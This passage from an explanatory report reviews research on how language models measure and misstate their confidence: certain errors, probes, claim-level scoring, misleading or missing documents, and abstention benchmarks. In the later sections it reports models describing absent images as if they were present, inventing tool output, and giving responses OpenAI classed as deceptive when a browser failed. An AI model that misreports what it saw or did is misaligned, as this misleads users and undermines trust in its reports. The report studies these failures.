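| Right in all six attempts | 65–67% | 31–35% |
| Right in some attempts | 3–4% | 5% |
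| Right in no attempt | 29–32% | 60–64% |
| Share of known questions answered wrongly after a new introduction | 4–6% | 7–14% |

Even harmless prompt introductions caused errors. Llama first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

A model can give six correct answers even when its knowledge is not secure. A model that answers correctly in 90 percent of samples has a 59 percent chance of getting all five sampled attempts right. The knowledge test also included three solved examples in the prompt, while the later prompts had only one. Some of the errors may therefore come from having fewer examples rather than from the new introduction.

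To check the classification, Simhi and colleagues used steering, the kind of intervention that Kumaran and colleagues applied to Gemma's activations. Simhi's team calculated the difference between the average activations for correct and for wrong answers, then added a scaled copy of it in 48 attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the text. Steering supplies no new facts about a question, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer.

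On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification, though steering still failed on about four in five errors that the model should have been able to correct. The corrections on unknown questions suggest that six failures do not always mean the model lacks the answer.

Kim and colleagues test a model's knowledge by starting with a wrong answer and looking for any wording, instruction or sampling setting that produces the right one without adding hints. They used 30 paraphrases of each question but found that about ten were enough for fairly stable labels.

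Their test classifies an error as a semantic illusion if the model succeeds even once, so it can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. For the typical semantic illusion, the Gemma model in the study was right on only 17 percent of paraphrases and the Llama model on 13 percent. Many of these answers would fail the six-out-of-six test in *HACK*.

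### How many of these errors are certain

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that minimised

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

They calculated this using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which makes the threshold stricter. Suppose that raising t would exclude another 20 percent of wrong answers and another 5 percent of correct ones. This is worthwhile in a balanced sample, but in a natural sample of 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, it would exclude 45 correct answers to catch 20 errors, so the rule would keep the lower threshold.

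Between 9 and 43 percent of errors on known questions exceeded the certainty threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. High-certainty errors were much rarer as a share of all known questions. With realistic prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to 9 percent of the Natural Questions items it knew, and 40 percent of those errors had a high first-token probability, so it made high-certainty errors on about 4 percent of the items it knew. On TriviaQA, that share was about 1 percent.

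The threshold for "high certainty" here can also be lower than a system might use in practice. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of *HACK*, used the same rule, which gave Mistral a threshold of only 0.5 for one set of prompts. About 20 percent of Mistral's errors exceeded that value, but a system that required 0.9 to answer would have withheld many of them. The first token's probability is also an incomplete measure of certainty. In the earlier lighthouse example, it would cover "187" but not the uncertainty about the final digit.

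Instruction tuning made this problem worse. About 20 percent of the instruction-tuned Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, so they would have passed even the stricter threshold. The percentages of errors made with certainty in *HACK* partly hide this change because *HACK* recalculates the threshold for each model, and the threshold can rise when a model becomes more certain of everything. By first-token probability, the share of errors made with certainty rose from 18 to 22 percent on TriviaQA after instruction tuning, but fell from 40 to 29 percent on Natural Questions.

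These results would matter less if errors made with certainty were random. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced such errors under different introductions. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either, and compared it with the overlap between random selections from all errors, certain or not. The averages below are for Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability.

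| Base model | Certain errors | Random selection of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemma | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The overlap also exceeded chance when certainty was measured with semantic entropy, and the earlier study found the same pattern with two other introductions. Noise alone therefore does not explain these errors. But with sets of equal size, a similarity of 0.26 means that only about 41 percent of Llama's certain errors under one introduction were also certain errors under the other.

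The researchers induced all these errors by changing the prompt, so the percentages do not show how often models make errors with certainty in ordinary use. The models were also small, openly available ones from 2024. The largest, Gemma-2-27B, was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain. Kim and colleagues checked that their labels also stabilised on newer open models, including Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B. Most of the evidence from newer commercial models concerns agreement among samples and does not test whether the model knew the answer.

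### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, so it cannot distinguish five samples that wrongly give 1874 from five that correctly give 1878.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models are wrong when all their answers to a question have the same meaning. In such cases, Qwen3-8B was wrong 44 percent of the time on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 25 percent of the time on TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 23 and 14 percent. The accuracy of a rule that accepted every unanimous answer would therefore vary greatly with the questions and the model.

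Larger models do not necessarily make fewer of these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking whether samples agree could therefore detect a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

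*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that models without access to external tools became more factual mainly by storing more facts, and improved less at separating what they know from what they don't. It also conjectures that models may lack the information needed to separate truths from errors perfectly. This conjecture fits the way the two types of error changed with size.

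*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, usually by sampling ten responses to each query and grouping them by meaning. Among queries with a hallucinated response, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 percent on a set of financial summaries.

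Pawar and colleagues grouped responses by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two long summaries may look nearly identical by this measure even if they give different company names or amounts, so the 99 percent figure does not mean that the models repeated exactly the same false claim almost every time. A method that used the degree of similarity, without grouping the responses, had an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. Grouping therefore discarded useful differences between the responses.

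The problem extended beyond summaries. Across the seven datasets, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4, compared with the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for older models. The studies used different questions and grouping methods, so the gap does not measure a decline over time, but it does show that good results on older models do not guarantee good results on new ones.

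Token probabilities recovered some of the missing information. Pawar and colleagues used them to measure uncertainty on queries whose responses all fell into one group. Depending on the dataset, 21 to 56 percent of the hallucinated queries had lower uncertainty than the median query without a hallucination. An uninformative signal would give about 50 percent, so token probabilities helped considerably on some datasets and not at all on others.

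### Using the scores behind the probabilities

Ma and colleagues try to separate unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones using logits, the raw scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. For a token with logit zᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With only two candidate tokens, whose logits are 20 and 15, the first has a probability of 0.993. Logits of 12 and 7 give the same probability. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits still contains information, because logits tend to be higher for material like the training data.

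The semantic energy measure treats −z as the energy of a token and averages it over the answers in a group. In the example, the first token has an energy of −20 in one case and −12 in the other, and the lower value, −20, indicates greater certainty. When all the samples had the same meaning, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.50, while semantic energy reached 0.59 to 0.67.

Despite that improvement, many wrong answers still score better than right ones. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge a theoretical weakness. The usual training loss depends on probabilities, so it does not directly control the overall level of the logits. Any connection between that level and reliability results indirectly from how developers set up and train the network.

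### What probes add

Probes use a model's activations, which may contain information that is missing from its answers. Tan and colleagues compared probes with other methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across these models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
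| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because this test includes only errors on which the samples agreed. Its score can even fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary more than these errors do. Token probability, P(True) and probes also became less accurate on self-consistent errors, although probes remained useful. Those declines are more informative because the selection did not directly use these methods' scores.

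Simhi and colleagues also found that probes caught a larger share of errors made with certainty than methods that used prompts or certainty scores. Adding more of these errors to a probe's training data improved the result slightly.

Probes have an especially large advantage on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report an AUROC of 0.94 for a probe on Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for P(True). Across the four models in this comparison, probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and semantic entropy 0.55 to 0.60.

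On three more conventional datasets, the probe's advantage almost disappeared because the model's output already separated right answers from wrong ones. P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, and the probe, a simple classifier of the model's activations, scored 0.91 to 0.97.

The TruthfulQA comparison may also unfairly favor the probes. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers and read the resulting activations. Users need to assess answers the model wrote itself, which may contain different errors. Semantic entropy also isn't designed to choose between two supplied answers to the same question.

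Transfer to new data is a bigger problem. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three conventional datasets. On HaluEval, the scores were between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rate wrong answers as more likely to be correct. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did separate its right and wrong answers, but along a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

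Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUROC on a dataset left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models with at least a billion parameters. The smaller GPT-2 models improved very little. Tan and colleagues found better transfer from a single dataset, but they moved probes between two sets of short factual questions. To find out whether a probe works on medical or legal questions, a developer would need labelled answers from that field.

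Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction their probe found affects what a model writes. Moving Qwen2-7B's activations along this direction changed the error rate on TruthfulQA from 61 percent at one extreme to 52 percent at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore somewhat influences the answers, but most of the errors remained even at the best setting.

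### What only an outside source can settle

A probe can detect a misconception only if the activations for the false answer differ from those for true ones. They can differ when the training data also contains corrections. A model that tends to call Sydney the capital of Australia has probably also learned from texts that name Canberra. But if every text about the Lindmoor lighthouse said it opened in 1874, the model might represent that date in the same way as any well-supported fact, and only a source such as the harbour records could show that the lighthouse opened in 1878.

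A second model can sometimes help detect these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. To exploit this difference, Tan and colleagues gave one model's answer to another and trained a probe on the second model's activations. They then took a weighted average of the scores from both models' probes. This raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on self-consistent errors in the dataset that the probes had not trained on.

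For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger second model worked best. When the second model was Llama-3.1-70B, the best weighted average gave its probe 85 percent of the weight. When it was Qwen2.5-72B, its probe got 100 percent, so Qwen2.5-7B's activations contributed nothing to the final score. Much of the improvement came from consulting a stronger model. A stronger model would not help with a falsehood that both models had learned from similar texts.

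Rewording the question is a simple first step that can show whether the model can already produce the right answer. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues examined, 15 percent concluded that models needed external knowledge, but most of these had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would fix the error.

Their comparison of 14 methods suggests why the distinction matters. Correction methods worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which remained the hardest errors to correct even with external knowledge. Detection methods most easily flagged answers in which the model had already expressed doubt. They had more trouble with confabulations, for which the model's internal activations were more informative than its output.

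## Long answers and answers drawn from documents

Most calibration tests use questions with short answers that are either right or wrong. A biography or a research summary may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. If such an answer has a single confidence score of 0.9, a reader can't tell whether 90 percent of its claims should be correct or whether there is a 90 percent chance that it contains no errors.

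### A paragraph with five claims

Suppose someone asks a model about the Lindmoor lighthouse, and the model writes: "The lighthouse stands on the north pier and is 31 metres tall. It opened in 1874. Edith Marr designed it, and it was her first lighthouse." A program splits the paragraph into atomic claims, which each state a single fact, and scores each one. A person then checks the claims against the harbour records.

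| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The Lindmoor lighthouse stands on the north pier | 0.98 | Yes |
| The Lindmoor lighthouse is 31 metres tall | 0.92 | Yes |
| The Lindmoor lighthouse opened in 1874 | 0.95 | No, in 1878 |
| Edith Marr designed the Lindmoor lighthouse | 0.90 | Yes |
| The Lindmoor lighthouse was the first that Marr designed | 0.85 | No, the second |

The average score is 0.92 and three of the five claims are correct, so the calibration gap is 0.32. Five claims are too few to judge a model, so a tester would combine the claims from many answers and compute the calibration error the same way as for short answers.

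The average predicts the share of claims that are correct, but the probability that the whole paragraph is correct is lower. If the scores were calibrated and the claims independent, that probability would be the product of the five scores, or 0.66. Neither number identifies which claims are more likely to be wrong.

A system that scored each claim separately and used a threshold of 0.88 would withhold the false claim about Marr's first lighthouse and keep the three correct ones. It would also keep the wrong opening date, a confident hallucination. Splitting an answer lets a system keep some claims and withhold others, but doesn't correct a score that is too high.

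### How to split, score and check an answer

In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that needs only the model's text output:

1. The model writes its main answer and, if needed, N further answers to the same question.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts claims of at most 15 words from the main answer. It replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone.
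3. Each claim c receives a verification score, ver(c), such as the confidence that a model states in it.
4. The program computes freq(c), the share of the N further answers that also contain the claim, and combines the two scores:

conf(c) = α freq(c) + (1 − α) ver(c)

5. A correction fitted on separate questions stretches or shrinks the scores to match the observed share of correct claims.

The researchers use held-out questions to choose the weight α, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the claim about 1874 has a verification score of 0.95, but only six of ten further answers give that year. With α = 0.5, its combined score falls to 0.78.

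Grading every claim by hand is slow. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes an automatic method. The o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer, and another instance of o3 looks them up on the web in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a similar grader, which agreed with human reviewers on 75 percent of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did. Still, because the two disagreed on a quarter of the claims, small differences in measured error rates are quite uncertain.

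Error rates per claim and per answer can also change by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. The newer model made more claims per response. If a model makes ten independent claims per answer and 5 percent of its claims are wrong, about 40 percent of its answers contain an error. That figure stays at about 40 percent if the error rate per claim falls by 23 percent but the number of claims rises to 13. OpenAI measured the change on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so the change may differ in ordinary use.

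### What splitting can lose

Claims in the same answer often depend on one another. If Marr did not design the lighthouse, it cannot have been the first she designed. The last claim in the example therefore can't be more probable than the one before it, and multiplying both scores counts the same doubt twice. Counting it once raises the probability that the whole paragraph is correct from 0.66 to 0.73.

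Errors within an answer can depend on one another. If a model confuses two people with the same name, every claim in a biography may be wrong for the same reason. A tester should therefore calculate confidence intervals from the variation between answers, not between claims.

A claim's meaning can change when it is extracted without its context. "According to local legend, the first keeper was a smuggler" may be true even if "The first keeper was a smuggler" is false. The extractor can also misread a pronoun. If it wrongly takes "It" in "It opened in 1874" to mean the port, the wrong claim will be checked. Splitting a sentence into separate claims may also remove the connection between them. "The port grew because the lighthouse opened" could be false even if the port grew and the lighthouse opened.

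The number of claims depends on how finely the extractor divides the text. The first claim in the example could become three: Lindmoor has a lighthouse, it has a north pier, and the lighthouse stands on that pier. The share of correct claims would then rise from 60 to 71 percent, although the paragraph is the same. Two models' claim-level results are comparable only if the same extractor processed both, and even then the comparison can mislead if one model writes more trivial statements.

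Scoring claims is also harder when a model reasons before answering. Abbasli and colleagues found that extracting claims from DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning produced many intermediate steps with poorly calibrated scores, which diluted the score of the final answer. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer.

### A test of claim-level calibration

Abbasli and colleagues compared their method with scores for whole answers on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's questions often contain false premises, or untrue assumptions. For example, "When did Lindmoor's second lighthouse open?" has a false premise if the port has only one lighthouse.

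The study used six models but reports claim-level results from its own method for only five. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of these models. The whole-answer scores come from token probabilities, except for DeepSeek-R1's, which come from confidence values in its output text.

| Model | TriviaQA, whole answer | TriviaQA, claims | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, claims |
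|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

On TriviaQA, the claim-level method reduced ECE for only two of the five models. For the three small models, rescaling the whole-answer confidence scores worked better, with an ECE below 0.05 in each case. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.006, but its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.62 and its Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.208, so its confidence scores matched its average accuracy but were less useful for identifying errors.

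On TruthfulQA, expected calibration error rose for every model except DeepSeek-R1. Abbasli and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result to false premises, on which the model confidently makes false claims and the method reproduces its misplaced confidence. They conclude that such questions need an outside check, such as a search or cross-examination by a second model.

The paper's figures do not fit this explanation well. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was only 0.002 for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. Since the model's scores ranked answers worse than chance there (AUROC 0.37), the average could be this low only if the grader had marked almost everything correct. An ECE of 0.412 would then mean that the scores were much too low. This result is therefore weak evidence that models repeat misconceptions with high confidence, although other experiments do show this.

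Both datasets also consist mainly of questions with short answers, so this study hardly tests the strongest argument for splitting, which concerns long answers that mix true and false claims.

### Support and truth

Many systems give the model documents to work from. A user may supply a contract to summarise, or the system may search a collection and add the passages it finds to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A claim in the answer can then be false, unsupported by the documents, or both.

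Suppose the model had written its paragraph about the lighthouse from a guidebook that gives the location and the height, misprints the opening year as 1874 and does not mention Marr. The five claims cover all four combinations:

| | Supported by the guidebook | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | It stands on the north pier; it is 31 metres tall | Edith Marr designed it |
| **False** | It opened in 1874 | It was the first that Marr designed |

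Three of the five claims are true and three have support, so the calibration gap is 0.32 on either test. But the tests give different results for two claims. A test based on truth counts the claim that Marr designed the lighthouse as correct, even though the guidebook doesn't support it. Readers of a summary would wrongly assume that the guidebook names her, and the model could just as easily add a false name next time.

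The false but supported claim fails a check for truth but passes one for support. Repeating the guidebook's date of 1874 was right if the user asked for a summary of the guidebook, but wrong if the user wanted to know when the lighthouse opened. A document-based system may therefore need separate scores for truth and support.

### When the document is misleading

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested how false documents affect a model's uncertainty. It used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets that include passages with the answers. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the passages to include plausible errors. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one.

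Correct passages made most answers right, and misleading passages made most of them wrong. To see whether the models' uncertainty changed too, Zhou and colleagues used the K largest logits, a₁ to a_K, which are the raw scores behind the token probabilities:

uncertainty = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

Higher logits mean lower uncertainty. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked to name the president of the United States. Without a passage, it answered "Joe Biden", and its two largest logits for the first token were 30.6 and 25.9. With a passage about the election of a fictional "Oliver Trump", it answered with that name, and the logits were 45.3 and 32.0. The uncertainty calculated from these two logits (K = 2) fell from 0.034 to 0.025, although the second answer was more wrong.

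Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly wrongly with a misleading one. The misleading passage contradicted what the models had learned in training, so it should have raised their uncertainty. Instead, uncertainty generally fell and varied less in all three models. Correct passages also reduced uncertainty, so low uncertainty did not show whether a passage was accurate.

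This comparison, however, used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer. Some of these may be predictable words that have little to do with the fact, so the result does not show that uncertainty was equally low for the decisive name or date. Low uncertainty may also be reasonable if it is read as confidence that the passage supports the answer, but it is misleading if read as confidence that the answer is true.

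Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations. On TruthfulQA, the probes had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for average token log-probability. But they tested the probes on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics questions, not on the rewritten passages, so it is uncertain whether probes can detect errors caused by a misleading document.

### When the document is missing

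If a user forgets to attach a file or an upload fails, any specific description of the file's contents is unsupported, even if it happens to be true. To test for such errors, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT‑5.

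OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such situations by removing important content from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The 9 percent figure therefore shows that training can reduce this behaviour, but it may poorly predict how the model behaves when other kinds of input are missing.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reports these shares of attempted answers in the missing-image test:

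| Instructions on the form of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that the image is missing. But the share also rose under lenient instructions, so strict prompts can't explain all of it. Software often needs a bare number or label, so the strict prompts may be closer to many automated uses. A later model had a related weakness in health conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that this model asks for context much less than GPT-5.2 and does worse when information may be missing.

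Other developers' models behave similarly. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All the models described images that weren't there without expressing doubt, on average in more than 60 percent of cases. When given extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most models did so in 90 to 100 percent of cases.

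*Mirage* measures confident wording, but other scores might reveal more doubt. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from the same non-existent scan 200 times, its answers varied between normal results, several diseases and no diagnosis. Comparing repeated answers could therefore flag some of them, although each one looks certain by itself.

The study also shows how much a test can miss if it checks only whether answers are true. On six widely used image and video benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and scored over 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. It had learned to use clues in the questions, so its correct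 answers had no support in any X-ray. A tester can detect this by asking the same questions with and without the image or document. If the answers hardly change, the model is not relying on that source.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's test uses 500 prompts that require tools the model does not have and 500 with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing a tool or its output on 84.8 percent of the missing-tool prompts. A broken search tool poses a similar problem. When the browser did not work, OpenAI classified 61 percent of o3's responses and 11 percent of GPT-5's as deceptive. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 9.1 percent.

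### Whether retrieval and citations reduce unwarranted confidence

Working web access usually makes answers more accurate. HumanProgress, quoting *Nature*, gives OpenAI's error rates on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers. With browsing, 0.8 percent of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent without it. For o3, the rates were 5.1 percent with browsing and 7.9 percent without it.

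Citations let readers check a claim, but the citations can also be false. Without web access, GPT-5 got 39 percent of its citations wrong, about half as many as GPT-4o. Even a real source may not support the claim, so a tester has to check both that the source exists and that it supports what the model wrote.

These error rates come without confidence scores, so they do not show whether retrieval narrows the calibration gap. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that this depends on how many passages are misleading. Suppose a model without documents has an average confidence of 0.75 and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 0.05. With documents, its confidence rises to 0.95, and it is right 95 percent of the time when the passage is accurate but only 10 percent when the passage is misleading. If a share m of the passages are misleading, its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.85m and its gap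 is 0.85m.

With these numbers, retrieval widens the gap once about 6 percent of the passages are misleading, but it improves accuracy until the share reaches about 29 percent. Between these two shares, retrieval makes the system both more accurate and more overconfident. A developer who measured only accuracy could miss the growing number of errors above the threshold.

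## How overconfident current models are

Most direct measurements of the calibration gap come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Developers seldom publish calibration results, and a leading test of the newest models' factual knowledge collects no confidence scores. The test lets a model decline a question and counts its right and wrong answers, which shows how often the model answers wrongly when it could have said "I don't know". Frequent wrong answers suggest that a model is overconfident, but not by how much.

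### Wrong answers from the newest models

The test is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models. Its original 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining neither gains nor loses points, so a model that declined every question would score 0.

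The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part, or declined. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. The rate applies only to the remaining 43 percent of questions, so the model gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, not 86. Subtracting those 37 from its 57 correct answers gives its net score of 20.

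In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience and released the result as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the new version, 67, and that GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the original with 44. The table gives answers per 100 questions. "Max", "xhigh" and "high" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

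| Model and setting | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 1.1 | 65 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 4% | 64 or less |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1 | 65 or fewer | 21 or fewer | 60% or less | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 1 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | 1 | 65 | 22 | 64% | 43 |
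| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 1 | 57 | 37 | 86% | 20 |

Some of these numbers are calculated from the published ones and may be off by one because of rounding. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from the rankings. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is at most 64, because it is not in the top three and the third-highest score is 64. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy is at most 65 percent, because it is not among the three most accurate models and the third answered 65 percent of questions correctly.

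Gemini 4 Argon gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 on the same questions, but it also left many more questions without a full answer. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an error is. If Gemini 4 Argon were right on 60 percent of the questions, its hallucination rate would imply 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 would then score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one.

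A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had a rate of 1 percent on the original version. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model is right on 60 questions, wrong on 20 and declines 20, so its rate is 20/40, or 50 percent. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67 percent.

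Net scores on the original version rose quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 40, seven points ahead of the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed that lead mainly to higher accuracy. Higher accuracy reduces errors even if a model is no better at detecting which questions it would get wrong.

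The next Claude model answered more questions without improving its net score. Figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) imply that, per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the additional answers were right about half the time. These answers leave the score unchanged when an error loses one point, but they would harm a system that needed answers to be 90 percent reliable. Anthropic reports the same pattern in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory and gave more right and more wrong answers.

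### Stating the penalty in the question

A model may answer too often simply because nobody has told it the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The rule can be a penalty of L points for a wrong answer or, equivalently, partial credit of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

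They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions in February 2026, using four models at their default settings and GPT-4.1 as the grader. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
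| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more questions than the other models, but the answers it did give were about as unreliable as those of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Declining often is therefore not enough to make a model's remaining answers trustworthy.

The researchers then told the models the rule, using credit for abstention that corresponded to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule improved every model's average score:

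| Model | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The score is c − Lw, where c is the share of questions answered correctly, w is the share answered incorrectly, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. It is negative when the share of given answers that are right, c/(c + w), is below L/(1 + L). At a penalty of 3, the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence, but fewer than 75 percent of each model's answers were right. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90 percent were right.

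Kalai and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly overconfident. The behaviour they observed could come from inflated confidence or from a failure to apply the stated confidence threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not follow a stated threshold literally, and these models may also have answered questions on which their own confidence was below the threshold. An experiment that also recorded confidence scores could distinguish between the two explanations.

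The result for a penalty of 9 is also sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 92 are right. Its total is 92 − 72, or 20 points. If the grader marks three of the right answers wrong, the total falls to 89 − 99, or −10. The result for a penalty of 3 is less sensitive, since the same model would still have 56 points after those three mistakes.

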